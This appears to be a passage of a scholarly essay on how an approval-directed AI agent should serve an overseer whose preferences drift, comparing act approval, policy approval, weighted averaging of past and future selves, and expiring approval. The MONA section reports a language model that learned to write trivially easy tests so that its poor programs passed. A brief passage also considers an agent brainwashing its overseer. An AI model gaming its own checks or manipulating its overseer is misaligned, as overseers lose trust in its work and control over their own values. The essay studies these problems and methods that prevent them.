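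At the last step, the act with the highest rating is the best one. When Hugh rates acts at the step before, he assumes that the agent will take that best act next, so the top-rated act there begins the best two-step plan. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that the top-rated acts together make up the best policy. (The blackmailing researcher's virus is again an exception.) But the argument holds only if V stays the same throughout. If Hugh's values change before the last step, he will have based his earlier ratings on an act that he no longer approves.

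*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how badly this can turn out. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he does both, the gifts will cancel each other out. He ranks the four possible results as follows, with 1 as the best.

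| Result | His ranking at 20 | His ranking at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the left-wing gift | 1 | 4 |
| No gifts | 2 | 2 |
| Both gifts | 3 | 3 |
| Only the right-wing gift | 4 | 1 |

Suppose that at 20 a man prefers to make a left-wing gift whatever he will do later, and at 60 he prefers to make a right-wing gift whatever he did before. An agent that managed his money by act approval would make both gifts, although at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both. If he instead approved a policy at 20, the agent would make only the left-wing gift. That would avoid the waste of making both, but it is the result he likes least at 60. The agent would not keep the money under either method.

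### How long the overseer should think

Christiano also worries that deliberation could change Hugh's priorities. If Hugh thought about a question for a very long time, or realised he was in a thought experiment, he might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he lived in a simulation. Christiano therefore suggests asking what Hugh would say after a few hours, perhaps while "sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". A few hours of thought are easier to predict than years, and they leave Hugh less time to take up unexpected lines of thought.

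The remedy gives up some of the imaginary Hugh's usefulness, because he could think for longer than a real person has time to. A few hours of thought should be enough to decide whether to dig up a bed of beans, but perhaps not to plan an estate for the next thirty years.

Approving acts one at a time still answers part of Holton's case for settling things in advance, that people judge badly when tempted. Christiano's agent predicts what the overseer would say after a few hours of quiet thought, so a passing impulse need not determine her answer. A bias that lasts longer than those few hours would still affect it. Preference drift would too, because this method only limits changes that happen while she is deliberating. The gardener could spend an afternoon thinking carefully in March and another in June, and reach contradictory answers.

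### Time-slice rationality

Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that rationality does not require people to be consistent with their earlier selves, though many people would say that the gardener owes hers some consistency. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Hedden defends two principles about time-slices. The first is that the attitudes a person ought to have now do not depend directly on her attitudes at other times. The second is that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should count in the same way as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

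Hedden tests these principles on a physicist called Fickle Frank, who goes through four interpretations of quantum mechanics in a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but a group of physicists who disagree with one another does not. In Hedden's view, this is because the physicists have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. If the physicists shared all their evidence, they would have to agree too. This replaces the natural explanation that a person must agree with herself over time but need not agree with others.

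One of Hedden's arguments comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a teletransporter in New York destroys a woman's body and creates perfect duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. Hedden thinks we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from the evidence she has, without settling that dispute. Hedden's other argument is that being rational means being sensible given one's perspective on the world, and that this perspective consists of one's present state of mind.

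*Time-Slice Rationality* deals only with beliefs, which differ from tastes in a relevant way. Frank makes a mistake because his evidence, which hasn't changed, determines what he should believe. If nothing comparable determines whether the gardener should prefer beans or flowers, she breaks no rule by wanting one in March and the other in June.

Hedden's dissertation answers the charge that preferences like the nobleman's are irrational because they lead to self-defeating sequences of acts. According to the charge, he is bound to do something he ought not do, because he either fails to make a gift he ought to make or makes both gifts and carries out a sequence he ought to avoid. Hedden replies that the "ought" of rationality applies only to a person's options, which are the decisions he can make at that moment.

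A theory of rationality should give advice that a person is in a position to follow. Hedden imagines a hiker who could ford a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Whether she can ford the creek depends on facts she may not know, but she can always decide to try. Similarly, the nobleman can decide at 20 to make the first gift and refuse the second, but that decision may not control what he does at 60. Both gifts can then result from decisions that were each rational when he made them.

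Hedden compares the nobleman's case to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People do not usually conclude that the two prisoners together form one irrational person, and Hedden thinks they should not conclude this about the nobleman's younger and older selves either.

This does not excuse cyclic preferences. Hedden sketches a separate argument that they are irrational even if nobody ever exploits them. If a person has more reason to want roses than lavender, and more reason to want lavender than dahlias, she cannot also have more reason to want dahlias than roses.

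Hedden's view gives act approval only limited support. The defence of the nobleman assumes that he cannot bind his later self, or doesn't know that he can. Hedden says that if the nobleman believes he can settle both gifts at 20, it is irrational for him to decide only on the first. An agent that faithfully carries out a policy lets him settle both. By Hedden's standard he should then approve the policy of making only the left-wing gift, and a gardener who cares in March only about what she wants at that time should approve beans for the whole summer. Neither the gardener in March nor the gardener in June has to defer to the other, so the view shows that act approval isn't irrational, but not that an agent should follow the later self.

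In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality to argue against updateless decision theory and makes a similar distinction. A person who can truly bind her later self should do so whenever that prevents a loss. But an intention alone neither binds that later self nor obliges her to follow through, just as endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to obey it. DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate what their intentions can do. This counts against McClennen's resolute choice, which relies on resolution alone, but not against policy approval, where the agent does the binding.

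Other philosophers think that rationality imposes some requirements across time. Podgorski (2016) argues that its rules govern mental processes, which take time, and *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one such rule, that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. If that is right, a gardener who approved a greenhouse in March is under some pressure in April to choose the glass, but the rule would not require her to finish a greenhouse she no longer wanted.

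### Planning around later approvals

An overseer who cannot bind herself can still plan as a sophisticated approver does. Strotz thought it irrational to obey an old plan merely because it had once been the best, and treated a person's future disobedience as a constraint on her plans, much like a limited budget. Economists describe such planning as a game among her successive selves. A policy σ is an equilibrium if, at every time t and after every history h:

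σ(h) = the act a with the highest Vₜ(a | h), given that the agent will follow σ afterwards

Each self approves the act she likes best, knowing how later selves will respond. Nobody has to keep a resolution, because no self could get a result she rates higher by approving a different act when her turn comes.

Such foresight can stop an overseer from approving a series of changes that returns her to where she started. The gardener described earlier prefers roses to lavender, lavender to dahlias and dahlias to roses. Suppose her bed starts with lavender and the agent will offer at most three replantings. She pays for the first, which replaces the lavender with roses. When the agent then offers dahlias, she knows she would later pay to replace them with lavender, which she likes less than roses, so she refuses and keeps the roses.

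The result depends on whether refusing one offer prevents the next. Hedden describes a version, due to Tom Dougherty, in which a person gets every offer no matter how she answered the earlier ones. With flowers in place of Hedden's pies, the gardener starts with a rose, a lavender and a dahlia in separate pots. The agent offers her a lavender for a dahlia and 10p, then a rose for a lavender and 10p, then a dahlia for a rose and 10p. Even if she foresees all three offers, each trade looks like an improvement whatever she does later, so she accepts them all and ends up with the same flowers and 30p less. Foresight does not help the nobleman either, because he prefers to make the first gift whether or not he will make the second.

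In one example of present bias, foresight changes nothing. Suppose the overseer has £120 to spend on plants over three months. Her satisfaction each month is the logarithm of what she spends that month, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. As in the repair example, she gives present satisfaction full weight and all later satisfaction half.

| Method | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
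|---|---|---|---|
| Policy approved before month 1 | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| Naive act approval | £60 | £40 | £20 |
| Sophisticated act approval | £60 | £40 | £20 |

The naive approver spends £60 in the first month and plans to spend £30 in each of the others, but in the second month the same bias leads her to spend £40. The sophisticated approver knows that she will divide whatever remains two to one. With logarithmic satisfaction, that uneven split reduces her satisfaction by the same amount however much money is left, so knowing about it gives her no reason to spend more or less in the first month. Selden and Wei note that the economist Robert Pollak had already found that naive and sophisticated planning lead to the same spending for this kind of satisfaction. Judged before the first month, spending £60, £40 and £20 is worth only as much as spending about £36 every month, so either approver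 has in effect lost £11 of her £120.

In the repair example, by contrast, foresight avoided most of the extra cost. However, a sophisticated approver can never do better than the best policy by her initial ratings, because she chooses only among the policies that her later selves will carry out. She may also spend resources controlling those selves. If the gardener expects to turn against fruit and vegetables by June, she might have the agent plant apple trees in March because they would be too expensive to remove. An overseer can therefore precommit even when she approves one act at a time.

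### Newer versions of the proposal

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, tries to separate Christiano's idea from the training methods Christiano proposed for it, which Byrnes doubts would work well. Byrnes follows Demski in stressing that the current human evaluates the agent's plans. If the agent considers brainwashing her into approving of everything, it must go by what she thinks of that plan now, and she will probably reject it. The same rule covers gentler influences, such as taking the gardener to flower shows until she loses interest in beans. She judges that plan in March by her March values. The rule thus gives her some control over changes the agent would cause, but none over changes from other sources.

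Byrnes describes two obstacles to having a human approve every plan. First, there are too many plans for the human to inspect, since a person going about the day already considers several every second and an advanced AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI must therefore consult a learned substitute for the human, which may come to differ from the real person. Second, the substitute shares the human's limits, so it could not judge a plan for advanced nanotechnology that the human would not understand.

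The first obstacle is especially serious when preferences drift. A substitute that learned the gardener's tastes in March will keep approving beans in June unless someone updates it. The agent would ask for approval before every act, as Christiano intended, but would still be following her old preferences.

Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that approval-direction can work in an intelligent being. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, so Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him, but is put off by imagining how appalled Hugh would be. Byrnes adds that the admired figure could also be Jesus or a cartoon character. But neither could tell Alex about a change of mind. One reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that the post is meant to clarify one idea and contains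 no plan for aligning AI.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, test a form of step-by-step approval in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. Ordinarily the agent learns to maximise the total reward over a whole task, so it may take a bad early step that makes later rewards easier to get. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it learns to maximise only the reward for the current step. That reward includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later, so the agent can still learn long plans if she sees the point of each step. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training it learned to write trivially easy tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on unseen,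 high-quality tests. MONA also prevented multi-step cheating in a loan-application task and a simple grid world. None of these experiments included an overseer whose preferences changed.

An overseer who used MONA while her preferences were changing would have to account for that change when making her forecasts, because the training gives the agent no reason to plan for her later ratings. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to make the forecasts. In the most cautious one, she imagines finishing the task herself and approves a step if it would help. A naive approver would imagine finishing it according to her present tastes. For example, she would give a high rating in March to digging a trench for beans, then have the agent fill it in in June because her tastes had changed.

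She must also decide how much work counts as one step. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Filan that an agent might work for an hour before someone judged its approach, instead of working for a day before someone judged the result. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people could not recover. Drift is another reason to keep steps short. If the gardener approved a whole summer's work as one step, her agent would again be growing beans in June.

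## The case for dividing authority among earlier and later selves

Act approval and policy approval each consult one of the Russian nobleman's selves at a time. As a result, his agent never keeps the money, even though keeping it is his second choice at both ages.

The agent could instead average both selves' scores for his four possible results, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, assuming equal steps between them. Making no gifts scores 3 at both ages, so its average is 3 however the agent weights the two selves. The left-wing gift alone scores 4 at age 20 and 1 at age 60, so its average exceeds 3 only if the younger self has more than two-thirds of the weight. Likewise, the right-wing gift alone averages more than 3 only if the older self has more than two-thirds. If each self has more than a third of the weight, the agent keeps the money.

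### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends this way of deciding. The book grew out of Pettigrew's own long indecision about adopting a child. Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as a group that has to make a joint decision. For an overseer choosing a policy π, the rule is to pick the one with the highest value of:

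V(π) = Σₛ P(s | π) × [α₁U₁(π, s) + α₂U₂(π, s) + … + αₙUₙ(π, s)]

Here s is a way things might go, including how her values develop. P(s | π) is the probability she now assigns to s if the agent follows π, and Uᵢ(π, s) is how much her self at time i values that outcome. The weights α add up to 1 and may differ from one s to another.

The formula averages her utilities over time but uses only her present beliefs. Pettigrew argues that all her selves want their beliefs to be true, so they have no complaint if she relies on her own best estimate, as long as it takes account of what she knows about their beliefs. They would have a complaint if she relied only on her present utilities, because those utilities don't aim at a goal that all her selves share.

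Suppose the overseer is choosing between policy X, which grows vegetables, and policy Y, which grows flowers. Her tastes have been moving towards flowers, and she expects that to continue.

| | Value of X | Value of Y | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's self | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| This year's self | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Next year's self | 1 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With weights A, X scores 2 + 3 + 0.3 = 5.3 and Y scores 0 + 2 + 2.7 = 4.7, so the agent grows vegetables. With weights B, X scores 3.9 and Y scores 6.1, so it grows flowers, although she still prefers vegetables when she makes the choice.

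An average can also select a compromise that none of her selves likes best. If the three selves valued a half-and-half garden at 7, 5 and 7, it would score highest under both sets of weights, with 6.0 under A and 6.2 under B. But this depends on some of her selves getting more than half the benefit from half a garden. If each self valued the mixed garden midway between the other two options, its score would always fall midway between theirs, and it could never win.

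A choice can also determine which later self a person becomes. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is deciding whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. Police work would make her more conformist, and she would then value being a police officer at 10. Conservation work would leave her values unchanged. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, the police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, even though she now prefers the conservation job.

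Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a group's verdict should lie no further than necessary from its members' views. In the garden example, scores of 6 for X and 1 for Y would be needlessly far from all three selves' scores, because 7.5 and 2.5 are closer to each self's. The closer scores are a weighted average that puts 0.375 of the weight on last year's self and the rest on this year's.

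### Who sets the weights

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide what to do partly by what one wanted ten years ago. If he is right, last year's self should have no weight. Brandt attributes an apparent counterexample to Derek Parfit and James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, Bill, a lifelong atheist, has always valued facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, which suggests that his past values still count.

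Pettigrew thinks the example fails because Bill's values haven't changed. He still values facing death as an atheist, but fear is keeping him from acting on that value. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who converts after standing for days before Michelangelo's *Pietà*, then is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. When she asks for a priest, she is acting on her new values, and few people would object. An agent looking after Bill and Brenda would have to tell a passing fear from a real conversion, even though both make the same request.

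Pettigrew's own argument for giving weight to a past self's preferences starts with a case about two people. Roshni's grandmother did hard manual work to put Roshni's mother through school, and later gave up her own interests to teach Roshni. The grandmother has died, and Roshni, who leans slightly against going to university, goes because her grandmother wanted her to. Pettigrew thinks this is a sound reason, and that a person may likewise owe something to a past self whose sacrifices she now benefits from. By this reasoning, a gardener who spent her weekends last year digging vegetable beds has some reason to grow a few vegetables this year, even if her preferences have changed.

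More generally, Pettigrew suggests that a decision-maker give more weight to selves who are more closely connected to her present self, through shared memories and beliefs or through similar values. She can take these connections into account, but rationality puts few limits on the weights she chooses.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this leaves the theory offering little practical guidance. In one of the book's cases, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10 percent of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The averaging rule can support either decision, depending on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew's remarks about connectedness favour Fernando's present self, so he should sign. Burri then imagines Fernanda,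 who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning she should commit the money to portraits, though it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her more generous later self. The theory can allow this if moral considerations help set the weights, but then those considerations largely determine the decision. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

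Burri's objection is more serious when an agent does the averaging, because the agent needs the weights, or a rule for finding them, before it starts, while a person can set them anew for each decision. Averaging is meant to replace policy approval and act approval, but both are special cases of it. Giving all the weight to the overseer's first self amounts to policy approval with no deferral provision, and giving it all to whichever self is present amounts to act approval. People who disagree about which of the two methods to use will therefore disagree about the weights.

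### Comparing one self's values with another's

Averaging also requires all her selves' values to be on the same scale. Decision theorists usually measure how much someone values a result by the risks she would take to get it. This fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between her values, but the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all of next year's numbers in the garden example would represent that self's preferences equally well. But with weights A, the doubling would raise X to 5.6 and Y to 7.4, and the agent would switch from vegetables to flowers.

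Pettigrew considers several ways to find a common scale. One is to score each self's worst result 0 and her best result 1. A person could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures, because the worst torture would now score 0 and the ice cream would score higher. Another, which Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Jacob Ross, is to find two results that a person values as much after the change as before. Aneri has no such results, even though she might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as ever, because a complete description of any result includes her job, and she now values every such result differently.

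Pettigrew's solution is to compare the change in a person's desire for something with the gaps between her earlier desires. Suppose that in March the gardener valued beans at 10, marrows at 7, flowers at 4 and gravel at 1. In June she judges that her liking for beans has fallen by the old gap between beans and marrows, so beans are now worth 7. She also judges that her liking for flowers has risen by the old gap between marrows and gravel, so flowers are now worth 10. These two judgments are enough to put both selves on one scale. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, because they don't have to sense the absolute strength of their desires.

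These comparisons are harder for an overseer who is approving a policy. In June, the gardener has to remember how she felt in March, though an agent that recorded her March ratings could help. To approve a policy in March, she has to predict comparisons that she will only be able to make in June.

Even with a common scale, the result can depend on how finely she describes the possibilities. Pettigrew takes this problem from the philosopher Matthias Hild and gives the example of two friends, Maura and Noni, deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Both value staying at home at 0. Maura would value a film about the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and she is 75 percent sure it is about the president. Noni's values are reversed, and she is 75 percent sure it is a drama. Each therefore values seeing *Washington* at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, so together they prefer to go.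 But if they average their values for each kind of film separately, each kind averages −1, so together they prefer to stay at home.

Pettigrew concedes that the same thing can happen to the selves of one person, unless she knows how her values will develop and will learn nothing new in the meantime. The remedy is to describe each result in enough detail to include everything any of her selves will care about. In March, for example, the gardener must describe the flower beds by colour and scent, even though she may not care about either until June.

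### When the weights change

If the weights depend on how close each self is to the present one, they change as time passes. Suppose the overseer always gives half the weight to the self who is judging. She divides the rest between the other two, giving more to next year's self than to last year's and more to a nearer self than to a distant one. Her three selves value X and Y as before, and she correctly foresees all this.

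| She judges in | Weights on her selves in years 1, 2 and 3 | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Year 2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Year 3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

She approves X in the first two years and abandons it in the third, although she has learned nothing. Averaging makes this dynamic inconsistency less abrupt, because each self has some regard for the others, but does not remove it.

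Giving all her selves equal weight would prevent the reversal, because X would score about 5.7 and Y about 4.3 in every year. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights, because they could alienate her from her own decisions. If someone had to weigh fifty years of other selves equally, her present self would hardly count in her own choices. Pettigrew also denies that a person is irrational just because others could exploit her inconsistency.

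That defence may satisfy a person who is deciding for herself, but an agent that changes its plan every time the weights shift can waste her money. She could avoid this by fixing the weights at time 0 and having the agent keep to them. Her first self would then dictate how much each later self counts, though no longer what grows in the garden, and a later self might object to the weight she was given.

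### Preferences about preferences

Another way to settle a conflict between selves is to ask which preferences the overseer would prefer to have. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all, but wishes he were a little more like his light-hearted friend Gail. If he spends time with her, his tastes will move towards hers. That would be a waste of time by his present tastes, but he should do it according to his preferences about what his tastes should be. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed a similar approach to major life decisions.

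Pettigrew has two objections to using preferences about preferences to settle these conflicts. The first is that they often change along with the preferences themselves. Someone who doesn't want children may also be glad not to want them, and after becoming a parent may be equally glad to want them. Appealing to a still higher level of preference could go on forever. The second objection is that it isn't obvious that the higher-level preference should prevail. A person who loves a television talent show but wishes she loved Handel could change her taste in entertainment, but she could also give up the snobbery behind her wish. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, calls Pettigrew's objections serious but suggests that the idea deserves more than the three pages it gets, especially as it comes back near the end of the book.

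In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong, who had praised approval for letting people express such preferences, describes a further problem. A man does not want to live past a hundred, but every year he wants to live until the next. His yearly wishes add up to living forever, so he has to give up one preference or the other, and he has no firm view about which. If he first meets a philosopher who favours long-term preferences, he will adopt that view permanently, and likewise if he first meets one who favours short-term preferences. Whoever schedules his meetings therefore decides what he will want, and an AI that helps people while learning what they want would often be in that position.

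In his example, Armstrong assumes that the first conversation settles the matter for good. If the man agreed to hear both philosophers before making up his mind, his view would depend less on which one he was scheduled to meet first. But someone has to decide that he should hear both, in what order and for how long, and he has no settled preferences on those points for the agent to follow either. Higher-order preferences are most useful for resolving such conflicts when they are already firm, as with a person who wants to exercise and is quite sure that she doesn't want anyone to force her.

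### Letting the last self judge

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a test that looks back from the end. They build on a model by Carroll and colleagues, who compare several objectives for an agent whose user's preferences change. A trajectory τ is the whole course of events up to a final time T, including what the agent did and how the person's beliefs and preferences developed. Writing θ_T for her preferences at the end, they allow a policy only if:

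D(τ; θ_T) < ε

D measures how dissatisfied she is with the trajectory when she looks back on it, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. D is high if she would have preferred some change that was readily available. Kanwal and Tran call the requirement that D not exceed ε reflective endorsement. It is one of five constraints, and others limit how far and how fast the agent may shift her preferences. The agent pursues her wellbeing within these constraints, so reflective endorsement can rule out a policy but does not pick one by itself.

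The veto belongs to whichever self exists at T. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on their choice of T, and they mention judging over a window of time as an alternative. In the garden example, suppose a policy passes if the gap between what a self gets and the best she could have had is at most ε = 3. If T falls in year 2, the gap is 0 for X and 2 for Y, so both pass. If T falls in year 3, the gap is 8 for X and 0 for Y, so only Y passes. If the test averages the gaps over all three years, X has about 2.7 and Y has 4, so only X passes.

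Two more of Pettigrew's cases show that endorsement at the end can be a poor guide even when nobody disputes the date for judging it. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. She would approve of either choice afterward, so the test gives her no reason to wait. Cheragh, by contrast, would regret either choice. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards until the novel fell short of them, and she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had, so neither option passes the test.

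A weighted average of her present and later selves' preferences does better for Deborah. If she would be equally happy as the mother of either child, her later selves' preferences cancel out, so any positive weight on her present self's preferences favours waiting.

In an essay on autonomy, Pettigrew describes another case, drawing on work by L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child he doesn't want. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad. Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence might rule this out, but a standard based only on his later approval would allow it.

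### Approval that expires

An overseer can also share authority with her later selves by approving a policy for a limited term. When the term ends, the agent must ask again, and she chooses by the preferences she holds then. If each term lasts n days, on day 0 she picks the policy with the highest V₀, on day n the one with the highest Vₙ, and so on. This is the same as act approval if each term covers a single act, and the same as policy approval if one term lasts as long as the agent does.

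Renewal limits lock-in without anyone having to set weights or compare utilities, because each self has full authority during her own term. If the overseer changes her mind mid-term, she is bound by the old policy for at most n days, and for n/2 on average if the change is equally likely on any day. The expiry date limits what Pettigrew calls "the dead hand of the past", and within each term she still has the stability that Bratman values in plans.

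The length of the term then matters a great deal. A gardener who renews every March and comes to prefer flowers in June will have beans all summer. If she renews every month, she will get her flowers by July, but the agent will have to dig up a half-grown crop. A rough calculation shows what she is trading off. Let c be the cost of each review, d the daily cost of living under a policy she no longer wants, and λ the average number of changes of mind per day. If she seldom changes her mind twice in a term, her average daily cost is:

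c/n + λ × d × n/2

This is lowest when n = √(2c/(λd)). If a review takes £10 of her time, an unwanted policy costs £2 a day, and she changes her mind about once a year, the best term is about 60 days. If she changed her mind four times as often, it would be about 30 days.

But this calculation counts every day under the old policy as a loss, which is how the later self sees it. The gardener in March may want a summer of beans and choose a ten-year term. Since she sets the length of the first term, her later selves can shorten the terms only after the first one ends.

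Renewal also leaves some of the problems with act approval unsolved. If the nobleman renewed his policy every ten years, his agent would still make the left-wing gift while he was young and the right-wing gift at 60. Present bias can also affect an overseer's choice on the day of renewal, as it did when the overseer approved a whole policy for the computer repair on the morning of day 1. She can reduce that risk by renewing before the new term starts, as Strotz suggested for other commitments, though she will then be bound by her earlier preferences for a little longer. If her preferences among flowers are circular, a yearly renewal with one alternative on offer will limit her to one pointless replanting a year, but it won't end them. The effects of some acts also outlast the term in which she approves them, as when a gardener plants apple trees because they would be too expensive to remove.

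Finally, the overseer also has to decide what the agent should do if the date passes and she has not answered. If it carries on, a busy or forgetful overseer may live for years under a policy she would not have renewed. If it stops, beans she still wants may die in an August drought while she is on holiday. She could have it water what is already growing and plant nothing new until she replies, but that is another policy, which she has to approve before the term runs out.

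## Whether choices made in advance differ from choices made in the moment

Dividing authority between an overseer's earlier and later selves is worthwhile only if those selves often disagree. Economists and psychologists have tested whether they do by asking people to choose in advance and again when the time comes, or by comparing people who plan with similar people who decide on the spot. A difference between plans and acts doesn't by itself favour approving policies in advance, because the plan may have been the mistake. Researchers would also need a standard for judging whether the plan was better, or evidence of whether the person later agreed with it.

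### Work and money

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, paid people at the University of California, Berkeley, to do dull work over seven weeks. The participants copied out blurry Greek letters in random order and cleared rows in the computer game Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. In week 1 they divided a batch of tasks between week 2 and week 3. In week 2 they divided it again, without seeing their earlier answers. Each time, they chose at several exchange rates, so putting off a task sometimes increased the total work and sometimes reduced it. One of their decisions, drawn at random, then determined the work they had to do. They received $100 in week 7 if they finished everything, however they had divided the tasks.

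In week 1, the 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks out of a possible 50 to week 2. When week 2 came, they assigned 24.1 to it, about 9 percent fewer. This corresponds to a present bias of β = 0.89, where 1 means no bias. When the same people divided $20 between earlier and later dates, β was 0.97 or higher, and a person's bias about work barely predicted their bias about money. Augenblick and colleagues think work gives the better test, because people can borrow and save money but cannot store up finished Greek transcriptions.

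The average bias is much milder than the β of one half in the computer repair example. By Sarver's condition, a naive approver with a β of 0.89 would put off a chore only if waiting a day raised its cost by less than about 13 percent. Costs in the example rose by at least 60 percent a day, so she would have approved the repair on day 1. But while about 56 percent of people showed present bias about work, 29 percent took on more work on the day than they had planned. A policy approved in advance would have held the 29 percent to less work than they were ready to do.

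People might have cut their work because they learned that the tasks were harder than they expected. To reduce this possibility, Augenblick and colleagues had everyone do ten tasks of each kind before every decision. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the cuts either, since participants made their later decisions an average of eight hours before the deadline. When the researchers included a second round of the experiment, the cut shrank to about 6 percent. The participants may also have been unusually patient, since they had signed up to work for six weeks before being paid.

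The experiment shows a modest gap between plans and acts, but not that 26.6 tasks was a better choice than 24.1. Calling the later choice a mistake means judging it by the preferences people had in week 1, as O'Donoghue and Rabin did with their long-run perspective.

### Gambles and trades

People also depart from plans when present bias can't be the reason. Barkan and Busemeyer tested this with two successive gambles in *Changing plans* (1999). In a later version, reported in *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, they made the first gamble compulsory. Before playing it, participants said whether they would take the second. They chose again after seeing how the first turned out, and some changed their answers. Barkan, Danziger and colleagues describe the usual pattern in *Framing reference points*. After an anticipated gain, people turn down a second gamble they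 had planned to accept, and after a loss, they accept one they had planned to turn down.

People had already planned for the result of the first gamble, so it was not relevant news. It is as if a gardener approved a policy of growing flowers if a test found lead, then wanted vegetables when it did.

A common explanation is that people consider the second gamble on its own when they plan, but combine it with the first result when they act. Suppose each gamble is an even chance of winning or losing £10. A person who has just won £10 must choose between keeping it and an even chance of £20 or nothing. If a second £10 would please her less than the first, she stops. A person who has just lost £10 could break even by playing again, and if a second loss would hurt less than the first, she plays on.

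In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among 187,521 customers of an online broker who bet on price movements, mostly of currencies. For every bet, the broker made them set a loss and a gain at which the bet would close automatically. They could change these limits later or close the bet by hand.

Forty-six percent of the traders usually set a smaller limit on losses than on gains, while 32 percent usually did the reverse. The rest usually set equal limits, which was the broker's default. Traders most often responded to a losing bet by moving the loss limit further away, and to a winning bet by closing it before it reached the gain limit. In the median bet, the gain limit was larger than the loss limit at the start but smaller by the time the bet closed.

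A trader may have good reasons to revise a limit, such as news about a currency. Half of the bets lasted less than about four hours, which left little time for news, but some could still have arrived. Heimer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison online with gambles whose odds everyone knew. Participants could bet 50 cents up to 26 times, each time with an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. One group of 99 decided after each round whether to continue. Another group of 99 set a gain limit and a loss limit before starting and could not change them.

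Among the planners who chose to play, 84 percent set a smaller loss limit than gain limit. On average, they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. The people who decided round by round tended to do the opposite, and were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it. The table compares how the planners' games would end with how the other group's games did end.

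| Final result | With binding limits (simulated from the plans) | Deciding round by round |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gain | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Overall loss | 48.6% | 35.8% |

The planners would lose more often than those who decided as they went, but their losses would be smaller and they would have a chance of a large gain.

A two-round game with £1 stakes shows why such a plan can look good beforehand and worse later. Suppose a person plans to stop if she loses and play again if she wins. She has a one in two chance of losing £1, a one in four chance of breaking even, and a one in four chance of winning £2. Her expected profit is 0.25 × £2 − 0.5 × £1 = 0, the same as not playing. But people often give a small chance of a large prize more weight than its probability justifies, which makes the plan attractive. If she wins the first round, playing again gives her an even chance of £2 or nothing.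 The chance of £2 is no longer small, and she may well prefer to keep the £1 she has won.

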